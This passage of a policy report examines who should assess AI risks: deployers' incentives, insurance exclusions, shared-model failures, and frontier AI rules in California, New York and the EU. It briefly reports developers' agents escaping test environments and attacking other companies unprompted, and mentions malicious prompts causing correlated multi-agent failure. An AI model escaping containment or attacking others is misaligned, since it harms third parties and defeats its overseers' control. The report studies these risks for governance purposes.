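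Murphy and Matthews's examples include Zillow, which lost $304 million after its algorithm overvalued houses, and Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in an hour through a faulty trading algorithm. Both companies had good reason to take the risk seriously because their own money was at stake. If firms can underrate risks to their own money, they may well do worse with risks to other people. But Murphy and Matthews picked these cases because they went wrong, and the rest of their evidence comes from general research on human judgement. They cite no study that compares a sample of AI risk assessments with what happened afterwards. Some assessors may instead overrate risks, such as a compliance team that is blamed for failures but gets no credit for launches.

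Their remedy is to replace intuition with 64 observable factors. Instead of asking how likely a biased outcome is, the team asks whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new, and how often bias has caused incidents before. As a rule of thumb, a score starts at 1 and rises by one for each factor that applies. A system with many users and very sensitive, very valuable data would score at least 4 for the impact of a data leak. The scores then go into a formula:

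Risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

The factors should make the first two scores harder to manipulate, and they leave a record that an auditor can check. But the formula is very sensitive to the third score, which measures how well the safeguards work. Suppose the hospital gives missed emergencies a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 5. If it rates its safeguards at 3 out of 5, the risk comes to 6. If an optimistic manager rates them at 4, the risk halves to 3, and a rating of 5 reduces it to 0. The hospital would therefore need evidence for the safeguard rating most of all, such as the share of missed emergencies that nurses catch. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in real organisations.

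### Deployers with few staff

Murphy and Matthews also point out that a hospital may have clinicians who understand medical risks but not AI, and data scientists who understand AI but have no training in risk management. A small clinic may have no data scientist, and would then struggle with the IBM team's second questionnaire, which requires someone who can interpret a developer's documents and notice what is missing from them.

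One reply is to ask less of organisations that do less with AI. The Treasury's framework begins with a questionnaire about how far a firm has adopted AI and sorts its 230 control objectives by stage of adoption, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. A small bank that is just starting can work through fewer of them. In Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs*, the partnership behind the framework says that it suits "financial organizations of all sizes". But a firm's stage of adoption is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A clinic with a single chatbot is at an early stage, but that chatbot may receive emergency messages.

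Another option is to explain the questions better. Piorkowski and colleagues add guidance to their questions for people who know little about AI, and the first questionnaire needs no technical background. This would help the clinic spot potential risks, but not measure them.

Sharing the work probably helps most. After its pilot, GovTech began building a central testing platform so that each team in the agency wouldn't have to write its own tests. A group of clinics could similarly share a common set of emergency messages for testing. Each clinic would still have to count how many such messages it receives and check who reads them at night, which a receptionist can do.

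Goh and colleagues also worry that testing by deployers could shift the burden of evaluation away from the companies that build frontier models. They intend their tests to complement the developers' own. This division of labour matters for the clinic, which can find out what its patients write but can't examine how the developer trained the model.

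## Which risks does a deployer have little reason to count?

A small clinic will miss some risks because it can't examine how the developer trained the model. It may also leave out risks it could reduce, because most of the harm would fall on other people, which economists call an externality.

The bank has a good reason to count wrong answers about fees, since it pays the refunds. It has much less reason to count a tiny chance that criminals take over its assistant and use it in a cyberattack that shuts down thousands of other companies. Those companies could sue, but the bank can't pay them more than it has.

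### When does a precaution pay?

Suppose a precaution costs c and removes a probability p of an accident that would cause total harm L. The most the deployer can lose is A. If the accident happens, the deployer loses L or A, whichever is smaller, written min(L, A). A deployer that cares only about money gains from the precaution if

c < p × min(L, A)

while society gains if

c < p × L

The two tests agree when the deployer can pay for all the harm, and they diverge when L is larger than A.

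Suppose each of 10,000 deployers adds a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a $10 billion loss. Each can lose at most $50 million, and a precaution costing $500 a year would remove its share of the risk. The precaution is worth $5 a year to the deployer ($50 million ÷ 10 million) and $1,000 a year to society ($10 billion ÷ 10 million). If all 10,000 took it, they would spend $5 million a year to prevent an expected yearly loss of $10 million, but none has a financial reason to take it.

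Larger deployers have more reason to take the same precaution:

| Most the deployer can lose | Value of the $500 precaution to that deployer, per year |
|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 |
| $500 million | $50 |
| $5 billion | $500 |
| $10 billion or more | $1,000 |

Shavell (1986) set out this reasoning in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Lawyers call people "judgment proof" if they can't pay everything they owe. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up too many risky activities. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Similarly, a small firm might let an AI agent make payments and send emails, even though it wouldn't if it had to pay for the worst outcome.

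### What if the assumptions are wrong?

The example assumes the deployer cares only about money. A public hospital may spend the $500 because its managers care about strangers. Reputation matters too, but A already includes it, because a scandal can't cost a company more than the whole business is worth.

It also assumes that victims can identify the deployer and win in court. If they succeed only one time in ten, the precaution's value to the deployer falls from $5 to 50 cents. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* treats the difficulty of finding the injurer as a separate problem from insolvency. This difficulty can affect small harms as well. The bank could afford to compensate customers who trade compulsively, but it has little reason to count their losses if they can't prove that the assistant was to blame.

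Shavell shows that a negligence rule gives a deployer a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a deployer that took proper care pays nothing under negligence but pays for any harm it causes under strict liability. If the deployer's risk is two in ten million and the precaution halves it, the precaution saves the deployer $5 under strict liability and $10 under negligence, both far below $500.

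Care is effectively cheaper for a firm that an accident would bankrupt, because it would lose the $500 to its victims anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that this objection matters little for rare disasters. In the example, the saving applies only in the one case in ten million where the accident happens, so it is worth a small fraction of a cent.

Two other assumptions are harder to defend. A deployer can't measure a one-in-ten-million risk from its own experience, so it may treat the risk as zero or greatly overestimate it. Deployers' risks may also be linked. If an attacker blocked by one deployer can try the next, a single deployer's precaution is worth much less than $1,000 to society. The precaution then helps only if nearly every deployer takes it, or if the developer builds it into the model.

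### Does limited liability matter in practice?

The best evidence comes from outside AI. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that find strong signs that firms take less care when they can't pay for the harm they cause. One of them, Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling, also suggests that compulsory insurance can help.

For AI, the evidence is mostly argument from particular cases. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls AI legal services a classic example, because early-stage companies with little money often provide them. A customer who loses a home through bad advice may find that the company has no money to pay damages. Suing also requires the legal help that the customer couldn't get before.

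Trout distinguishes harm to customers from harm to third parties. Customers can leave a firm with a bad safety record, so competition partly substitutes for liability. The victims of a cyberattack launched through the bank's assistant may never have been the bank's customers, in which case they can't punish it by switching banks. A deployer therefore has least reason to count risks that are large, rare and likely to harm third parties.

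### When many deployers rely on one model

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each face a 1% chance a year of a fault that disables their assistant. If the faults are independent, about ten hospitals lose their assistants in a typical year, and more than 30 almost never lose them in the same year. If all the hospitals use the same model and the fault is in that model, all 1,000 lose their assistants at once in about one year out of 100, and none do in the other years.

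Each hospital's own risk is 1% in both cases, so even a perfect local assessment wouldn't distinguish them. The difference matters because ten hospitals could probably pass their patients' messages to neighbours, but 1,000 could not.

Reliance on the same system, which researchers call "algorithmic monoculture", can cause harm even when nothing breaks. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a group's decisions can get worse when everyone adopts one algorithm, even if it is the most accurate choice for each member alone. For example, if two employers use the same ranking of applicants, both will overlook the same good candidate, a mistake the second employer might have corrected with a separate assessment.

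*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes measuring this by comparing how often every decision-maker fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes were independent, all three would refuse one good applicant in 1,000. If all three actually refuse 20 in 1,000, shared mistakes are 20 times as common as they would be by chance, but no bank can calculate this from its own records.

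In the paper's experiments, building on a shared general-purpose model didn't always make outcomes more alike, which surprised the researchers. Outcomes were consistently more alike when developers left the model fixed and trained only a simple layer on top than when they retrained the model itself. The experiments used CLIP and RoBERTa, which are much older and smaller than today's leading models, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants.

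Buying models from different developers may reduce risk less than it seems to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard problems. The paper also cites evidence that different AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. A hospital that uses one model to check another should therefore not assume that their errors are independent.

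The danger is greatest when the checker and the system it checks share a base model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one malicious prompt could make all the agents in such a system fail together, and that their agreement could look like confirmation.

Sharing a model has advantages too, since a developer can fix a fault once for everyone. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research suggesting that a shared system can help applicants find suitable matches, though it makes outcomes more variable for high-risk people. It also notes that many equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same person, so a market could sometimes use more varied models without losing accuracy. But a hospital that chose a less common model to add variety would bear any extra cost itself, while most of the benefit would go to other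 hospitals' patients.

### Small harms that add up

Some harms are too small for one deployer to notice. In the earlier example, the hospital's assistant received 1,000 emergency messages a year and missed 5% of them. Suppose 20 of those messages come from speakers of a minority language, and the assistant misses 10% of theirs. The hospital would expect two missed emergencies in this group instead of one. Even at a 5% miss rate, it would see two or more about one year in four, so it can't tell from two misses whether the assistant does worse for this group.

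Across 1,000 such hospitals, the assistant would miss 2,000 of these patients' emergencies instead of 1,000. The pattern would be obvious, but only if someone combined the records and the hospitals recorded language and missed emergencies in the same way. If hospitals left unequal performance off their tailored lists because they had never seen it, the pattern would be harder to find.

The same applies to false information, job losses and environmental damage, which one deployer may affect only slightly.

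### Hazards that only the developer can see

Some hazards arise during development, before anyone deploys the system. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and attacked companies without being instructed to, as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. A risk assessment by a deployer such as a hospital could not have prevented these attacks, because they began in the developers' own tests.

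After release, the developer still knows more than deployers do about the training data, the results of unpublished tests and any dangerous capabilities. It can also see patterns across all its customers. A criminal might spread an attack over 50 accounts so that each account looks harmless to the deployer responsible for it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that a developer loses most of its later controls, such as checking who its customers are and filtering their requests, once it publishes a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy). More of the work of managing risk then has to happen during training, and more falls to the wider ecosystem after release. A hospital that runs its own copy may be the only organisation able to monitor that copy.

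### Who do existing proposals ask to act?

MIT has a database of AI risks and a separate database of proposed ways to reduce them. The second database contains 2,206 measures from 47 frameworks and records which kind of actor should carry out each one, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*.

An earlier version, which Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, had 831 measures from 13 documents. They found that these documents concentrated on organisations that develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose systems. Regulators, purchasers, users and affected communities received less attention. These are some of the types of measure:

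| Type of measure | Number | Documents that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 of 13 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 of 13 |
| Monitoring after deployment | 50 | 9 of 13 |
| Model safety engineering | 38 | 7 of 13 |
| User rights and ways to seek redress | 19 | 5 of 13 |

A deployer could do some of the testing and most of the monitoring of its own application, but safety engineering inside the model is mainly the developer's job. It isn't always clear from a safety measure's name who should carry it out. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues found that documents use "red teaming", which usually means trying to make a system misbehave, for different activities by different people.

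The emphasis on frontier systems partly reflects which documents the team chose. Of the 831 measures, 170 came from a British government paper on frontier AI and 203 from the NIST generative AI profile. Both versions of the database leave out guidance for single sectors, so they probably understate what hospitals and banks have to do. They also cover only proposals, so they don't show what organisations do or whether it works.

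Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who rated the public and AI users as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all 24 risks but gave them at most moderate responsibility for addressing them. The experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The researchers conclude that, for the most severe harms, action by deployers would come "too late or operate at too small a scale".

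But developers have a similar incentive problem. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down to work on safety loses ground to competitors, while everyone else shares the benefit. Even a very rich developer can't pay for the largest disasters. So moving a risk from the deployer's list to the developer's assigns it to someone who is better able to reduce it but may still have too little reason to do so.

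### Can insurance bring the costs back?

In the example, insurance against the full $10 billion loss would cost each deployer about $1,000 a year, before the insurer's expenses and profit. No deployer would buy it voluntarily to avoid an expected cost of $5. Shavell makes the same point with smaller figures. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses they would never have borne.

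If the law made insurance compulsory, the effect would depend on whether the insurer could verify the precaution. If it could, it would remove the $1,000 charge for any deployer that took the precaution, so spending $500 would become worthwhile. If it couldn't, the premium would be the same either way and the deployer would lose even its original $5 incentive. Economists call this weakened incentive to take care "moral hazard". Shavell (2005) reaches the same conclusion about observation in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, and adds that such requirements may keep out firms that have few assets but worthwhile activities, which could include a small clinic.

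Many insurers are considering how to avoid covering AI risks. In January 2026, the insurance data company Verisk introduced optional wording that lets American insurers exclude generative AI harms from general liability policies. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the wording covers any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text. That definition would include both the hospital's and the bank's assistants.

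The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion applies even when a firm fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI. By July 2026, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes was seeing more insurers apply to regulators to use Verisk's wording, but nobody knew how many would adopt it.

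Correlated failure is one of insurers' main worries. In The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says the industry could bear a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. If 10,000 deployers each claimed $100,000 because of one faulty model, the total would be $1 billion. The insurer Chubb also warns in its guide for risk managers that dependence on the same suppliers may make losses more correlated. An insurer with thousands of customers therefore has a reason to count this risk, even though no individual customer would see it.

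An insurance exclusion removes that reason. The deployer has to pay for small losses itself, which may make it more careful to avoid them. But the exclusion doesn't increase what the deployer can lose in a catastrophe, and it leaves less money to compensate victims.

Not every policy excludes AI losses yet. In April 2026, Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* noted that traditional policies might still cover many of them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies didn't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reported that some British insurers have begun to state that they cover it. In October John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, said there had been very few claims so far and argued against broad exclusions. Brokers earn money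 by arranging cover, so they have an interest in keeping it available.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should reward careful firms instead of excluding AI from coverage. Insurers would then have to compare the safeguards of many deployers, which would be much easier if deployers described and tested them in the same way.

### Liability for developers

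*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, proposes another approach, borrowed from nuclear power. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for defined AI catastrophes, and nobody else would be liable. The law would require insurance and would cap liability at an amount well above what the developer could pay from its own funds.

In the example, the 10,000 deployers together create about a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $10 billion loss. A developer liable for the whole loss, and insured against it at a price that reflected the risk, would save about $10 million a year in premiums by removing that chance. It might also be able to build the safeguard into the model once, for much less than the $5 million the deployers would spend in total on separate safeguards.

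The drawback is that deployers would lose their financial reason to prevent these catastrophes. That hardly matters for a firm whose incentive was $5, but it could matter for a large bank that would otherwise have found the precaution worthwhile.

Trout, who was working for an AI insurance company when he wrote his 2025 paper, argues that insurance could help most with rare catastrophes that harm third parties. He doesn't expect the market to achieve this by itself, and proposes a narrow legal requirement and a specialist insurer for the main developers. He acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged firms to tick boxes and hide information. Liability insurance can't cover a criminal's deliberate attack, although it might cover a company whose carelessness made the attack possible.

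### Contracts and procurement

A hospital can ask in its contract with the developer for test results, prompt warnings about faults and compensation if the model fails. Such terms make the developer bear some of the costs its model causes, without a new law. A large health system, or a government buying for many hospitals, could insist on terms that a small clinic couldn't get.

The people most at risk from a catastrophe are not parties to the contract between the deployer and its supplier. A hospital has little reason to pay extra for terms that mainly protect strangers, and a promise of compensation is worth no more than the supplier can pay. Public purchasers could protect these people in their standard terms, since they are supposed to act for the public.

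### Should every deployer assess catastrophic risks?

Deployers know things that developers don't. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that harm comes from how people, organisations and technology interact, so making a model safer may not prevent it. It compares this with Hurricane Katrina. The authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system after the storm, but the broken levee was only one cause of the deaths, along with weakened public services and other failing infrastructure.

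This is a serious objection to leaving everything to developers, because a developer can't know that the hospital has nobody reading urgent messages at night. But the essay also recommends that deployers assess the risks of their own uses of AI, though not systemic risks, and calls for shared infrastructure to help small organisations. It differs from the expert survey mainly on how much a developer can achieve by changing the model. That probably varies by risk, since a developer can do more about a model's knowledge of weapons than about a hospital's staffing at night.

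Asking every small firm to complete a catastrophic-risk form could achieve nothing. If the form took ten hours of a manager's time at $50 an hour, it would cost each of the 10,000 deployers $500, as much as the precaution, without changing the chance of a catastrophe. Most firms would have no evidence for their answers, and many would copy the developer's.

A short list of required actions would be more useful. A deployer can limit its assistant's permissions, install security updates, keep logs and report strange behaviour to the developer. The clinic could do all of this without estimating the probability of a disaster.

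Some deployers should still do a full assessment. A company that makes synthetic DNA to order, or one that runs a power grid, may know more than the model's developer about how an AI failure in its own systems could cause mass harm. The number of employees would be a poor way to identify such deployers, because a small DNA company could pose a much greater danger than a large furniture chain.

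## Who must assess the catastrophic risks of frontier models, and do the rules agree?

The main rules on catastrophic AI risk, in California, New York and the EU, place duties on the companies that develop the most capable models, not on the hospital or the bank. As the previous section explained, developers can find and fix model hazards that deployers can't see.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, covers nine laws, bills and voluntary commitments up to June 2026. It finds that all nine call for developers to write a safety framework, assess risks, reduce them, and publish the framework in some form. But they differ on which models they cover, which risks a developer must assess, and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic.

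### Three sets of rules

California's SB 53 was the first US law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act originally differed from SB 53, but amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

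In the EU, the AI Act sets broad duties for providers of models with systemic risk, and the safety chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet them. The table compares AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

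| | California's SB 53 | EU Code, safety chapter | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | August 2025 for signatories, with enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Signatories whose models have systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
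| Risks named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | The same four kinds of weapon; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | As in California |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | No figure | As in California |
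| What developers must publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model, with redactions where necessary | Summaries of the framework and model reports, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | As in California, but the framework must go into detail |

A developer below California's revenue threshold still has to publish a basic report on each new model, but it doesn't need a safety framework. New York also requires large developers to file a statement about their ownership and contacts every two years and to pay a share of the regulator's costs.

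The public can probably read more under the two state laws than in the EU. The EU's regulator, the AI Office, sees more than the public does because signatories must give it their full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, but the AI Act still binds it. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that a company that has not signed must show compliance in other ways, such as comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

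### Where the risk lists differ

The clearest difference is harmful manipulation, which only the EU list includes. If a model made it cheap to deceive millions of voters with personalised messages, a developer that signed the Code would have to assess that risk. California doesn't require this, even if the deception could lead to riots that kill 60 people, because its law doesn't list voter manipulation.

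Both lists include cyberattacks, but California's covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It would leave out an attack on a power grid in which a gang directs the model step by step. The Code's entry includes making large attacks easier for people to carry out.

The EU list is also open-ended. As CSET notes, providers must always assess the four named risks and must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. In California, developers have no duty to look beyond the listed risks.

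Neither approach deals well with the hospital's missed emergencies. If an assistant used in 1,000 hospitals contributed to 60 deaths on different days, the deaths would not meet California's definition, which requires a single incident and one of the listed acts. Under the Code, they might count as a public health risk, but only if the risk is specific to the most advanced models, and an older model could miss emergencies too.

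The EU rules also cover more models. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those figures, the EU's threshold would cover about six times as many models as California's. Developers have released more powerful models since, so both counts are probably higher now.

California's SB 53 uses a figure of 50 people to define a catastrophe and applies to any "foreseeable and material" risk of that much harm, but it sets no probability threshold. One developer could release a model despite estimating a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in 1,000, while another could refuse to release anything above one in 100,000. Both could comply with the law if they followed their own published frameworks.

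### US federal bills and EU enforcement

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress as of 4 December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep any stricter requirements.

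The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but that provision has since changed. The original version used California's harm threshold but applied its basic duties to any developer that passed 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue. The revised bill still sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would go further, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. CSIS reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for early government access to models.

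The EU already has rules in force, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported their first test in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. Fines could reach 3% of yearly sales.

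Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these attacks, which began in the developers' own tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market. The Code still asks signatories to assess risks throughout development, including before release. SB 53 is clearer about this stage. It requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models and to send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months.

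### Each developer writes its own thresholds

Legislators have shifted responsibility for assessing catastrophic risks from deployers to developers, but they haven't made the assessment uniform. Each developer writes its own safety framework, so the frameworks are tailored to each developer rather than each deployer.

Under the Code, a developer divides each named risk into tiers according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer describes the safeguards that each tier would require, adds a safety margin for errors in its tests, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must withhold the model or add safeguards, then repeat the assessment. The Code doesn't supply the tiers, but the AI Office can question whether the developer's tiers are appropriate.

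SB 53 specifies even less. A large developer must describe in its framework how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and may use several tiers. Kodama and Chen point out that the framework then becomes binding, and that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of it. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

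This gives developers a reason to promise little. A promise to stop work at a particular test score gives the state much more to check than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. New York requires detail, which should help. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It has a point about thresholds in particular, since outsiders can't easily tell whether an unreleased model has crossed one.

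### Biological weapons: one test, three answers

All three sets of rules name biological weapons, but developers can measure this risk in different ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), an Oxford-led survey of the field, finds that many organisations look at "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, but use different baselines. Some compare a model with human performance or the world before it, some with their own previous model, and some with a competitor's.

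Suppose three developers each test a new model by asking novices to complete a difficult laboratory task. With each of the new models, 42% succeed. All three developers have promised extra safeguards if a model raises the success rate by more than 15 percentage points. The figures are illustrative:

| Developer's baseline | Success rate at baseline | Increase with the new model | Extra safeguards? |
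|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines only | 10% | 32 points | Yes |
| Its own previous model | 30% | 12 points | No |
| A competitor's current model | 40% | 2 points | No |

The developers agree on the name of the risk, the test and the limit, but only one adds safeguards. The second developer might never add any. If each of its next four models improves on the last by 12 points, the success rate will reach 90% without any single release breaking the limit. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem.

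SB 53 partly settles which baseline to use. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if it is already public in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger just because a competitor's model gives the same answers.

The Code lets developers compare a new model with a "safe reference model". If the new model scores no higher, apart from negligible differences, and no other evidence suggests greater risk, its developer can skip outside evaluation and the public summary. Models on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about them and has no reason to think they are unsafe.

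Even with a fixed baseline, a test score doesn't measure risk. The 42% shows how novices perform in a laboratory, but not how many people would try to make a weapon or could get the materials. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with older safety-critical industries, which set limits on the probability of harm. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable.

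### How similar are the published frameworks?

Company frameworks look fairly similar when compared by topic. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several of them with the Code's measures, and CSIS reports that they found a great deal of alignment. This is good evidence of a common procedure but weaker evidence of common thresholds, because two frameworks can both cover biological weapons while requiring safeguards at very different levels of danger.

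Companies' frameworks differ in their details. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute's companion document, *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), compares who oversees them. Google DeepMind had a safety council that would periodically review how the company applied its framework. Meta's framework didn't make clear which leaders were responsible. xAI had no such council, but made specific people responsible for specific risks. The institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

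A company's framework also doesn't show what the company does in practice. CSIS cites the institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological terrorism. It also cites a tracker of the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, in which Anthropic received a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse. These grades reflect the graders' own standards, and companies may have changed their practices since.

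Ziosi and colleagues say that setting acceptable risk levels is one of the field's unsolved problems. They add that capability tests are a poor guide to some risks, such as those to fundamental rights, because the harm may depend on who uses a model and on whom. For example, an employer can use a model unfairly even if the model isn't especially capable.

### Open-weight models

Developers lose most of their control over a model once they publish its weights, so they have to do more of the assessment before release.

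The Code reflects this to some extent. It requires safeguards that suit the way a developer plans to distribute a model and that withstand attempts to remove them by further training. One suggested measure is to delay publishing the weights. But the developer's duty under the Code to protect a model from theft ends when the developer publishes the weights, and doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

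That exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little from stealing a weaker model. But it also means that if one developer releases the weights of a very capable model, every signatory with a less capable one can stop following the security requirements in this part of the Code.

SB 53 treats publishing weights as deployment, so a covered developer must issue its report on the model by the time it publishes them. A developer that publishes weights without any framework is a harder problem. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories. If one of them put a model with systemic risk on the EU market, the AI Act would apply, but fining the developer wouldn't remove the copies already downloaded. A hospital that downloaded the model might wrongly assume that someone had assessed those risks.

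### Deployers who retrain a model

California counts later training towards its compute threshold for frontier models. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 3 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes it a frontier model.

The result is less clear when someone else does the later training. Suppose the hospital downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and retrains it on patient records using only 10²⁰ more. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, so the hospital probably isn't one and wouldn't have to give the state an assessment of the retrained model.

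This spares the hospital a task it couldn't do well. But a laboratory could use the same small amount of computing power to retrain the model on unpublished virology data. The original developer can test whether further training removes the model's safeguards, as the Code requires, but it can't test the effect of data it has never seen.

Legislators have struggled to decide which models derived from other models to cover. According to CSIS, SB 1047, an earlier California bill, covered retrained models if the retraining took at least 10²⁵ operations and cost at least $10 million. The governor vetoed it. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered "distilled" models, which are trained on a larger model's output, if the computing cost at least $5 million, but the state removed that rule. Neither rule would have covered the virology laboratory, whose computing costs would be tiny.

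According to CSIS, companies that retrain models have only light transparency duties in the EU. Ziosi and colleagues raise the wider problem that retraining blurs the distinction between a model's producer and its user. They note that there is no standard way to list an AI system's components and who is responsible for each.

### Agents with wide permissions

The bank might let its assistant make payments without an employee's approval. The developer knows how capable the model is, but the bank controls the model's access to tools and the level of human oversight, both of which the Code lists as sources of systemic risk.

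The Code deals with this by requiring developers to test a model with the tools they expect it to have, including any they know customers already connect to similar models. A developer could therefore test whether its model steals money when it has access to a payment system, but is unlikely to test the bank's exact set-up, with its particular spending limits and no one on duty at weekends.

Under SB 53, how the bank supervises the assistant can affect whether an event counts as catastrophic. If the assistant took more than $1 billion from customers' accounts with nobody watching, this could be theft without meaningful human oversight. If an employee had approved every payment without reading it, lawyers could argue about whether the oversight was meaningful, even though customers would have lost the same amount.

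Neither state law requires the bank to assess any of this. The developer's report must include the model's intended uses and general restrictions, but not the permissions the developer tested. If developers also published those permissions, the bank could see which of its own went beyond them and focus its assessment there.

### Should the thresholds be common?

The example of the three developers shows the main advantage of common thresholds, which is that they would make models easier to compare. A regulator or customer who reads that a model is "below the threshold" for biological weapons now has to study both frameworks to compare it with another model.

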